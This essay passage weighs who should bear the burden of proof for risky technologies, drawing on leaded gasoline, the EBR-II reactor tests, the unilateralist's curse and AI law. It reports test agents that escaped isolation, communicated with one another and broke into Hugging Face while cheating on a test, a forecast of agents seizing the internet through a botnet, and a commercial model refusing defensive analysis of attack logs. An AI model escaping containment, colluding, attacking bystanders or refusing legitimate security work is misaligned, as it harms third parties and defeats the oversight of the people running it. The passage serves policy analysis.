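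In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) draws on the historian Alan Loeb to explain why this rule suited the industry whether or not lead was harmful. If it was harmless, the company could go on selling it and nobody would lose. If it was harmful, the company could still sell it during the long time it would take to prove this, and the public would suffer the harm. Kilcher applied the same rule on a smaller scale when he asked his critics for an actual victim.

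The opposite rule, that a company must prove its product is safe, has a serious flaw too. Cole, an industry defender, pointed out in 1975 that nobody can be certain any substance is absolutely safe, so a company held to that rule could never sell anything. Kehoe's rule might have worked tolerably if independent scientists had been looking hard for proof of harm, but for decades hardly any were.

A committee of medical experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. They had studied few people for a short time. They warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Many newspapers reported that the committee had found the fuel safe. The Public Health Service then took Kehoe's advice and left further research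 to the industry. For about 40 years, most of that research came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the lead industry built and financed.

Both sides had made bad estimates. According to Kovarik, the committee member Reid Hunt tentatively estimated exposure from traffic at 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. He relied on a company test that seemed to show that most of the lead stayed in the engine. A government study in 1961 found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms in the air of three cities (Kovarik prints milligrams, presumably by mistake), so Hunt's estimate was at least 70 times too low.

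Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist who opposed leaded gasoline, overestimated how much lead people would breathe in. He calculated at the conference that a man on a busy street would inhale half a milligram in ten hours, which implies at least 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air. He had also told newspapers that one faulty car could spread poisoning and mania along Fifth Avenue. In 1930, a skeptic could fairly have called these claims alarmist. But Henderson had also warned, correctly, that the fuel would poison people slowly and that nobody would notice until it was used everywhere.

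Kehoe compared people who worked with the fuel to other Americans, and treated the amount of lead in ordinary people as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that this amount was about 100 times the natural level. Kehoe's comparison group had therefore been exposed to lead all along, so finding no difference between the groups proved very little. Kehoe recommended publishing Patterson's paper because he thought its conclusions were so wrong that somebody should demolish them. At a Senate hearing the next year, he still said lead was not an urgent public health problem.

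American courts then had to decide how much proof was enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarizes a ruling that overturned the government's first limits on lead in gasoline. Applying a standard close to Kehoe's rule, the court held that the agency had not shown that lead from cars was a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

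The full D.C. Circuit (1976) reversed the decision a year later and accepted that "a significant risk of harm" was reason enough to act. Leaded gasoline disappeared from American filling stations over the next two decades.

Between 1926 and 1985 Americans burned over six million tons of lead in their cars. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. American health authorities now intervene at 3.5. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children. They put the total loss by 2015 at 824 million IQ points, about two and a half per American. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) gives an estimate that ending the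 worldwide use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. These estimates come from models and could be well off, but even if they were several times too high, waiting for proof would have been a terrible decision.

### Eight days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The most important of these models was an unreleased research model. Agents in the tests escaped their isolated systems and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

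According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began breaking into outside systems on July 9 and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. They obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, but OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and told the public on July 21. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant.

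An AI developer's clean record is only as reliable as its monitoring and its willingness to report what it finds. Between July 11 and July 19, someone at OpenAI could have sincerely said that its agents had never attacked another company. Techdirt also describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki, and says OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before it became public.

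OpenAI was running an ordinary safety test, not trying to refute anyone. Hugging Face was still a bystander, because it had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Critics had long warned that capable agents might pursue a goal in ways nobody had approved, and these agents did so while trying to cheat on a test. This is strong evidence that such behavior is possible. It doesn't prove the more serious warnings about AI, just as the safety of coffee doesn't disprove them. The agents had weakened safeguards and a task that called for hacking, so the incident is also weak evidence of how often agents would do this in everyday use.

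Other people thought the attack was marketing for OpenAI's models. Casey Newton heard this from readers and, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, called it ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, hacked a partner and failed to notice for days. He thought it slightly more plausible that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

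The timing also suggests that the breach was not a publicity stunt, since Hugging Face announced it five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dodged journalists' questions about the breach, which would be odd if the company wanted publicity.

A third group blamed closed laboratories. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a more detailed case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. When Hugging Face asked a commercial model to analyze records of the attack, the model refused on safety grounds, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own computers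 without sending sensitive data to anyone.

Delangue's company depends on open models, but he and Ng are right that keeping a model from the public does not protect bystanders if its developer tests it carelessly, and that safeguards may help attackers if they cannot distinguish attackers from defenders. But publishing the research model would not necessarily have been safer. OpenAI could stop its own test runs and restrict access to the weights, but nobody could have done that with copies other people had downloaded.

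### A forecast that falls due in 2027

According to Sabin, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents working together could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. He thought the botnet would be hard to remove and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Several security experts told Sabin they doubted the prediction. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while agents need a lot of computing power. Somebody has to pay for that power, and a company that supplies the model can cut off access.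 Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality.

Others were more worried, including Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, who said that persistent swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Madduluri and the doubters could all be right, because agents might do that much damage without coming close to controlling the internet. Sabin notes that Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents' safety filters were off.

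Amodei gave a deadline and a rough cost, which is more than OpenAI gave in 2019. But he used the word "could" instead of giving a probability, and Dhamani reasonably asked what "take over" would mean. If September 2027 passes without incident, critics will probably add the botnet to the list of false alarms, while Amodei's supporters may say that better safeguards prevented it. That dispute would be much easier to settle if Amodei said now how likely he thinks a takeover is, what would count as one, and which safeguards he expects to matter.

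## Who may decide to run such a test, and how

Anyone who doubts Amodei's forecast can wait until September 2027 to see whether it comes true. A dispute over whether to release a model rarely lasts that long, because anyone with a copy can end it by publishing the model. Two students did this with GPT-2 after several other groups had kept their copies private.

Risky public demonstrations are subject to a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, some will overestimate the benefits, and the most optimistic person will go ahead despite everyone else's caution. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. The landowner Thomas Austin did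 so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The two students may well have been right about GPT-2, but the model would still have become public if they had been wrong.

### Ten developers with a copy each

Suppose that ten developers each have a copy of a model that is too dangerous to publish, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. So there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes it, although each developer is right nine times out of ten. For N developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is:

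P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five developers it is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, p, the chance that any one person thinks the step worthwhile, depends on how bad the step really is. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, p is 16%, and the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead is 58%. If it is three standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one goes ahead is under 1%. The curse mostly produces moderately bad decisions, because people rarely mistake an obvious disaster for a good idea. This is not very reassuring about AI, because experts disagree so widely that some of their errors must be very large.

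The 65% figure is probably too high in one respect, because developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a release would be 10%. But the model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, while a company that profits from a release has a reason to judge it safe.

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can already publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less risky, but Anthropic's caution did not limit what DeepSeek could publish.

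### Talking, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning first, as Connor Leahy did before he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. This doesn't always work, because people may not know who else has a copy, the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, and well-informed people can still disagree.

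A person can also treat other people's caution as evidence of danger. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's judgment is right 90% of the time. A developer who judges the model safe should be 90% confident. If a second developer judges it dangerous, the two judgments cancel out and the chance that the model is safe returns to 50%. If a third agrees with the second, that chance falls to 10%. Silence is weaker evidence than a refusal, though, because a developer may have kept quiet for lack of money or interest.

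Bostrom and colleagues show that people can make a similar correction without talking to each other. Experienced bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. In one of their examples, where any of four people could act alone, each should go ahead only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

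The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but act as the group decides ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If the ten developers vote and publish only if at least six are in favor, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming that they judge independently. Letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for everyone would reduce it to 10%. If a vote is impossible, each developer can estimate how it would go and act on the result. Biologists in the United States took a similar collective approach in 1974, when a large group of them paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

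### When the majority is wrong

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a lot of progress came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it.

They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggest that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. If past scholars were too obedient, the curse may have helped by pushing them towards the right amount of independence, but scientists today may not need the same push.

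These replies are reasonable but a little speculative. A better answer is that dissenters can usually make their case without endangering other people. Clair Patterson contradicted the leading expert on lead by publishing a paper, and Barry Marshall contradicted most stomach doctors by making himself ill. A rule against imposing risks on others without the group's agreement would not have stopped either of them. Ellsberg's case is harder because publishing the information was itself the disputed act, and the same is true of publishing a model's weights.

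Deference can also protect whoever is already in charge. For about 40 years, the main authority on leaded gasoline was a laboratory that the lead industry financed. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice may sometimes favor biased institutions. In AI, a vote among the companies able to build a model would include firms that benefit when a rival's product stays off the market. It would leave out people who had decided years earlier that such models were too dangerous to build, and everyone else the release would affect.

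Giving everyone a veto would be no better, because the most pessimistic person would then decide. If a release is safe, and each of ten bodies has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A majority vote avoids both problems if the right people are voting.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after the release of Opus 4, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. It nevertheless concludes that releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the even larger risk of AI escaping human control. The essay calls both estimates very uncertain. It also says that a company releasing such a model on its own judgment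 would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive" step. An impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, could make that choice more fairly.

### Who has to prove what

Whoever decides also needs to know what to do when the evidence is unclear. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that they should usually go ahead, and he puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology before it has done harm. His best argument is that people learn what is wrong with a technology mainly by using it. If a regulator blocks a useful product, the people it would have helped never find out what they missed, so nobody counts them as victims.

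In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer adds that rules made in advance can miss the harms that matter because nobody has thought of them yet. The history of Freon supports this point. Nobody could have proved in 1930 that Freon was safe for the ozone layer, and a rule demanding such proof would have left families with refrigerators that could poison them.

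Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the best case for precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity, but only where the harm could spread everywhere and be irreversible. They call this "ruin", and their main example is human extinction. For smaller harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

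They argue that trial and error fails when the first serious error ends the trials. Small risks of ruin also add up. Someone who takes 10,000 gambles, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, has a 63% chance of being ruined. Someone who has survived so far may think each new gamble is reasonable on its own, but if they keep gambling, they will eventually lose everything.

Thierer and Taleb's group both accept precaution for some irreversible catastrophes. But Thierer's book also lists high probability and immediacy of harm among the conditions that favor precaution, while Taleb and colleagues would act on a very small probability. Leaded gasoline is a problem for Thierer's list, which would have counted against precaution in 1925 because the harm to the public was slow and uncertain. He relies on lawsuits and product recalls to deal with harm afterwards, but a recall can't remove lead from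 a child's blood or a model's weights from a stranger's computer.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs any benefit. But refusing a technology can also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for example if the technology would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Their rule gives no way to choose when both options risk an infinite loss.

A simple calculation shows why neither default suits every case. Suppose that a release does one unit of good if the warning is false and H units of harm if it is true. On average, the release is worthwhile only if the probability that the warning is true is below:

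1 / (1 + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 50%, so the critic has to show that the danger is more likely than not. If the harm would be 999 times as large, the limit is 0.1%, and the developer has to show that the warning is almost certainly false. If the developer could stop the release after a tenth of that harm, the limit would rise to about 1%. The burden of proof should therefore shift towards the developer as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. Wrongly withholding a model is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because the developer can release it later, though people lose its benefits in the meantime.

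The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that victims cannot prove a developer was careless when the developer keeps the records of its design, training and safety decisions private. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer who keeps a model closed should have to show that the model did not cause a reported harm. This would prevent a repeat of Kehoe's arrangement, in which the public had the burden of proof even though the industry had the evidence. But a rule that applied only to closed models might encourage developers to publish their weights, after which nobody would have the records.

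Demanding proof of perfect safety would be unreasonable, as lead's defenders used to point out. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks only that people who want to build artificial general intelligence show that the risks are manageable. Engineers at a reactor in Idaho did something like this in 1986.

### Switching off the cooling at EBR-II

On April 3, 1986, engineers cut power to the cooling pumps of a nuclear reactor running at full power. They had first disabled the automatic system that would normally have shut it down. According to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, about 60 visitors came to watch, including 13 foreign specialists.

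Experimental Breeder Reactor II, or EBR-II, was a small reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in the Idaho desert. Its designers expected it to shut itself down if it lost its cooling. As the core got hotter, the metal fuel, the liquid sodium coolant and the surrounding steel would expand. More neutrons would then escape, and the chain reaction would slow. Skeptics had objected that nobody could prove this directly without risking serious damage to a reactor.

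The engineers worked up to the test over two years. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) describes the first group of tests, from June 1984, which the engineers ran in order of increasing severity. Safety groups at the laboratory and the US Department of Energy approved the analysis beforehand. The engineers predicted the temperatures before each test, with upper and lower limits. A computer recorded about 300 measurements every half second, and the engineers checked the results before deciding whether to go on to the next test.

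*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) lists 19 tests in which the pumps stopped and the normal emergency shutdown was off. The first six, in May 1985, were at a sixth of full power. Over the next group of tests, the engineers raised the power from half to full, with the pumps taking at least five minutes to stop. They then went back to half power and worked up again with the pumps stopping in about 95 seconds, as they would in a real blackout.

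For the last two tests, they predicted that the steel around the hottest fuel might reach 774 and 802 degrees Celsius, above the usual limit of 715. So to find out how much the fuel could stand, they first heated some in furnaces, and then kept a fuel assembly hot inside the reactor until its casing broke.

They also worked out what would happen if equipment failed at the worst possible moment. If a control rod slid out during a test, the fuel could get dangerously hot, so they cut the power to the motors that moved the rods. The rods could still drop in to stop the reactor. A special automatic shutdown would trigger if sensors in the core got too hot, and written procedures told the operators what to do if a measurement passed its limit.

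In the first of the two tests on April 3, the core heated briefly and then cooled as the reactor shut itself down. In the second, the engineers stopped the system that carried heat away from the sodium pool. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42 degrees, which was enough to stop the chain reaction. Neither test damaged the fuel. Pete Planchon, who led the tests, said his team had installed special systems to stop the reactor at any time but never needed them (Argonne National Laboratory, *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool*, 2002).

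By themselves, nineteen tests without damage would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. The evidence is much stronger than that because the measured temperatures closely matched the predictions. If the engineers had misunderstood the reactor, the early tests at low power would probably have shown it.

The article overstates the result, though, when it says that EBR-II proved the technology's passive safety "once and for all". The tests covered two kinds of accident in one small reactor. Planchon and colleagues relied on calculations to extend the result to larger ones, and expected reactors with oxide fuel to respond much less favorably.

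A 1955 reactor test shows how much preparation mattered. Walter Zinn's team stopped the coolant flow in EBR-I, a reactor in Idaho, and disconnected its automatic shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory says that Zinn knew the core could melt unless someone shut the reactor down at exactly the right moment, and that he had warned the government of this. The shutdown came slightly too late, and part of the core melted.

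Kotek (2016), in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor‑II Heat Removal Tests*, notes that the Chernobyl disaster came three weeks after EBR-II's final tests and overshadowed them. Chernobyl's operators were also running a safety test with protective systems switched off. They went ahead at a much lower power than planned, a level at which that reactor was unstable.

### Seven conditions for a fair test

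Some philosophers argue that anyone who introduces a risky technology is experimenting on society. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, proposes judging such experiments by the principles that protect patients in medical research: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices and being just. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* adds that a real experiment needs close monitoring and a way to stop it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* suggests that people should also be able to withdraw.

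Together with the usual practice in medicine and engineering, these ideas suggest seven conditions for a public test of a danger claim:

1. Both sides agree in writing on what the warning says and how to measure the harm. Psychologists sometimes do this in "adversarial collaborations", where researchers who disagree design a study together. For demonstrations of technology it is still only a proposal.
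2. The tester says in advance what result would count against him. This is established practice in medicine, where leading journals have since 2005 required researchers to register a trial before it enrolls patients. It is rare in arguments about AI.
3. The tester starts with the smallest and most reversible version. Drug trials and reactor tests normally work this way, and some AI developers do it voluntarily.
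4. The people exposed to the risk consent. Medical research requires this, with some exceptions. It is only a proposal for public releases of AI.
5. Someone independent looks for harm. Large drug trials often have a committee that sees the results before the researchers do. Few released AI models have anything similar.
6. A written rule says when to stop. This is common in drug trials, and EBR-II's engineers had such rules, but for AI releases it is mostly a proposal.
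7. The tester publishes the result whichever way it comes out. Medicine has this rule too, though researchers often break it.

Consent is the hardest requirement to apply. A company can't ask everyone a model might affect, and one person's refusal shouldn't be enough to stop a useful product. For large releases, the best substitute is probably a decision by a body that represents those people and has no stake in the outcome.

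Not every test has to meet all seven conditions. Someone testing an agent on their own laptop, with no internet connection, has little need for a monitoring committee. The conditions matter more as the risk to other people grows and the possible harm becomes harder to reverse.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, proposes giving a limited group access to a model first, then opening it to the public under monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before the weights are published, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's computers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this step because it offers such a service, but the step is still sensible. Before the company released its open model Inkling, four outside organizations tested it, and the company itself tried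 removing the model's safeguards.

Thinking Machines' plan does not yet specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or what would make the company pause. The company says it will publish stop conditions later, whereas EBR-II's engineers had theirs before they switched off the pumps.

Four earlier cases meet the seven conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Pettenkofer's cholera drink | Park's Tesla runs | Kilcher's GPT-4chan | Active Site's biology trial |
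|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed claim | No | No | No | Partly |
| Result that would count against the tester | None agreed | Obvious: the car hits something | None | Yes, registered |
| Smallest version first | No, a billion bacilli at once | Yes, mannequin, then adult, then child | Partly, one bot, then ten | Yes, a harmless stand-in virus |
| Consent | His own only | A parent's only | None | Yes, in writing |
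| Independent watch for harm | No | No | No | Partly, outside review |
| Way to stop | None after swallowing | The driver's brake | For the bots, not the weights | Participants could leave |
| Publication | Yes | Video | Video, with records on offer | Yes |

Scoring these cases by counting the conditions they met would be a mistake. Park did fairly well on starting small and being able to stop, but he put a five-year-old in front of a car. Pettenkofer exposed fewer people without their consent than Kilcher did, but he might have killed some of them. Active Site did best overall, though its trial could test only part of the warning.

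### What the person giving the warning owes

Doubters can meet the first two conditions only if the warning is specific enough to test. *Radical Optionality* argues that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. People who warn about AI can avoid this problem by stating what harm they expect, who would suffer it, how likely it is and by when.

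Even a very broad warning can be made more precise by breaking it into smaller claims, as an engineer might do when arguing that a bridge is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe. The smaller claims include that the first lethal failure would be final, and that an AI with harmful goals would hide them until people had lost control.

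If a dangerous AI would behave well during the demonstration, a harmless outcome would be almost no evidence against the warning. A dangerous AI could do this, but the possibility makes the warning very hard to refute, so people who give it should say what else would change their minds. They might point to a smaller claim that researchers can test safely, such as that today's models hide their goals when they have something to gain from it. Repeated failures to find this would not show that a much more capable AI was safe, but they should make the warning somewhat less convincing.

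A developer that calls its own model dangerous controls the best evidence, so it should also let some doubters test the model, including ones it did not choose. Most of the companies that questioned Anthropic's claims about Mythos had no such access. Each new user could misuse the model or leak what they find, but the developer can limit that risk by hosting the model itself and monitoring the tests. If it refuses even monitored tests, doubters can reasonably give its warning less weight.

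## What laws and company rules now cover

Nobody has to meet those seven conditions unless a law, a contract or an employer requires it. No major AI law deals specifically with public demonstrations. Whether a law applies to someone who deploys a system to disprove a warning depends on who they are, what kind of system they use and, often, whether anyone gets hurt.

### Europe's conditions for testing on people

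Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering public demonstrations meant to disprove warnings about AI. It allows companies to test certain "high-risk" AI systems on real people before putting them on sale. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists some of the fields covered, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment.

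The company first writes a plan that sets out the test's purpose, methods, location, length and participants, and how the company will monitor it. A national regulator has to approve the plan, though no reply within 30 days usually counts as approval. The test can last six months and be extended by up to six more, and the company must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants to give informed consent before the test starts. Article 60 lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and allows regulators to inspect the test unannounced. Recital 141 presents consent as one of the guarantees companies give in return for testing outside a "regulatory sandbox", where officials supervise the work.

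These rules protect bystanders less well than participants. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test and defines a subject as a person who participates in it. A job applicant ranked by an experimental system is clearly a subject, but drivers at a junction where such a system controls the traffic lights may not be.

The rules also apply only to "providers", roughly the people or companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Carmine Cupani owned his Tesla but did not develop or sell it, so the rules would not have applied to him even in Europe. Cars also fall under separate legislation, and *Art. 60a* of the EU AI Act lets EU countries set up their own schemes in which makers of such products can test them.

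Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bots were not high-risk by the Act's definition either. But since August 2026, anyone who provides a chatbot in the EU has had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Bots that posed as people on a European forum would probably break that rule even if they harmed nobody.

### A test that leaves the laboratory

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but did not.

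In October 2026 the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

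The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open one in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already disputed whether the Act covers such research.

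The lawyers have a good argument about unreleased models, because the exemption doesn't depend on the test going well. The Commission can answer that a break-in at a real company took place in real-world conditions, whatever the developer intended, and that developers have continuing duties for models already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act regulates models least before release, when they have the fewest safeguards.

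### Ten to the power of 25

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk.

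Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model would have little effect, because people would keep the copies they had downloaded.

An individual's release will rarely reach the threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

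operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

GPT-J, the model Kilcher fine-tuned, has about 6 billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which are fragments of words. Its training took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 700 times fewer than the threshold. Even if Kilcher had started from a much bigger model, he would not necessarily have been responsible for it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which is far more than it takes to fine-tune away a model's refusals.

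### Research rules with a narrow reach

In the United States, the main protection for people in experiments is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. It generally requires an ethics board's review and the participants' consent, but it mainly covers research that the federal government funds or carries out. Many universities apply similar rules to their other research.

US federal rules on research with human subjects usually don't apply to a company spending its own money. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this would affect the emotions in their own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. Cornell University, where two of them worked during the study, decided that the study did not fall under its ethics program because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

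University oversight can also be weak. The closest academic equivalent of Kilcher's experiment took place in 2024 and 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich had bots post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum to test whether the bots could change people's minds. Some bots claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counselor. An ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, which required posters to disclose the use of AI, but its advice was not binding. The researchers gave up their plan to publish after the forum's moderators protested.

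### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

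These frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Each company still writes its own framework, so it largely decides what the state can hold it to. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases" involving models that circumvent oversight.

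SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so if OpenAI had to report it, it was probably under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

Another clause forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they speak in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company could break this rule if it released a model and then knowingly exaggerated what the following months without incident proved. As written, the rule could also apply to a company that exaggerates the danger to make its model look powerful, though that would be hard to prove.

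New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will put similar duties on large developers and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's law, in its final form, bans the release of a model just because it is dangerous or requires anything from a student with a rented computer.

### Voluntary in Washington, up to a point

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. In practice, the government has gone further. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI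 Model Licensing System* (2026), describes this as licensing in practice.

In September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could provide some of the independent monitoring that most releases lack, but the accord does not cover companies that did not sign it.

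Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
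| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval needed before each advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, with power to block |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about cases where an agent harms someone outside the test. Its evaluators would examine models before internal use as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, announced it with two Democrats in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but regret that most of it would take 18 months to take effect.

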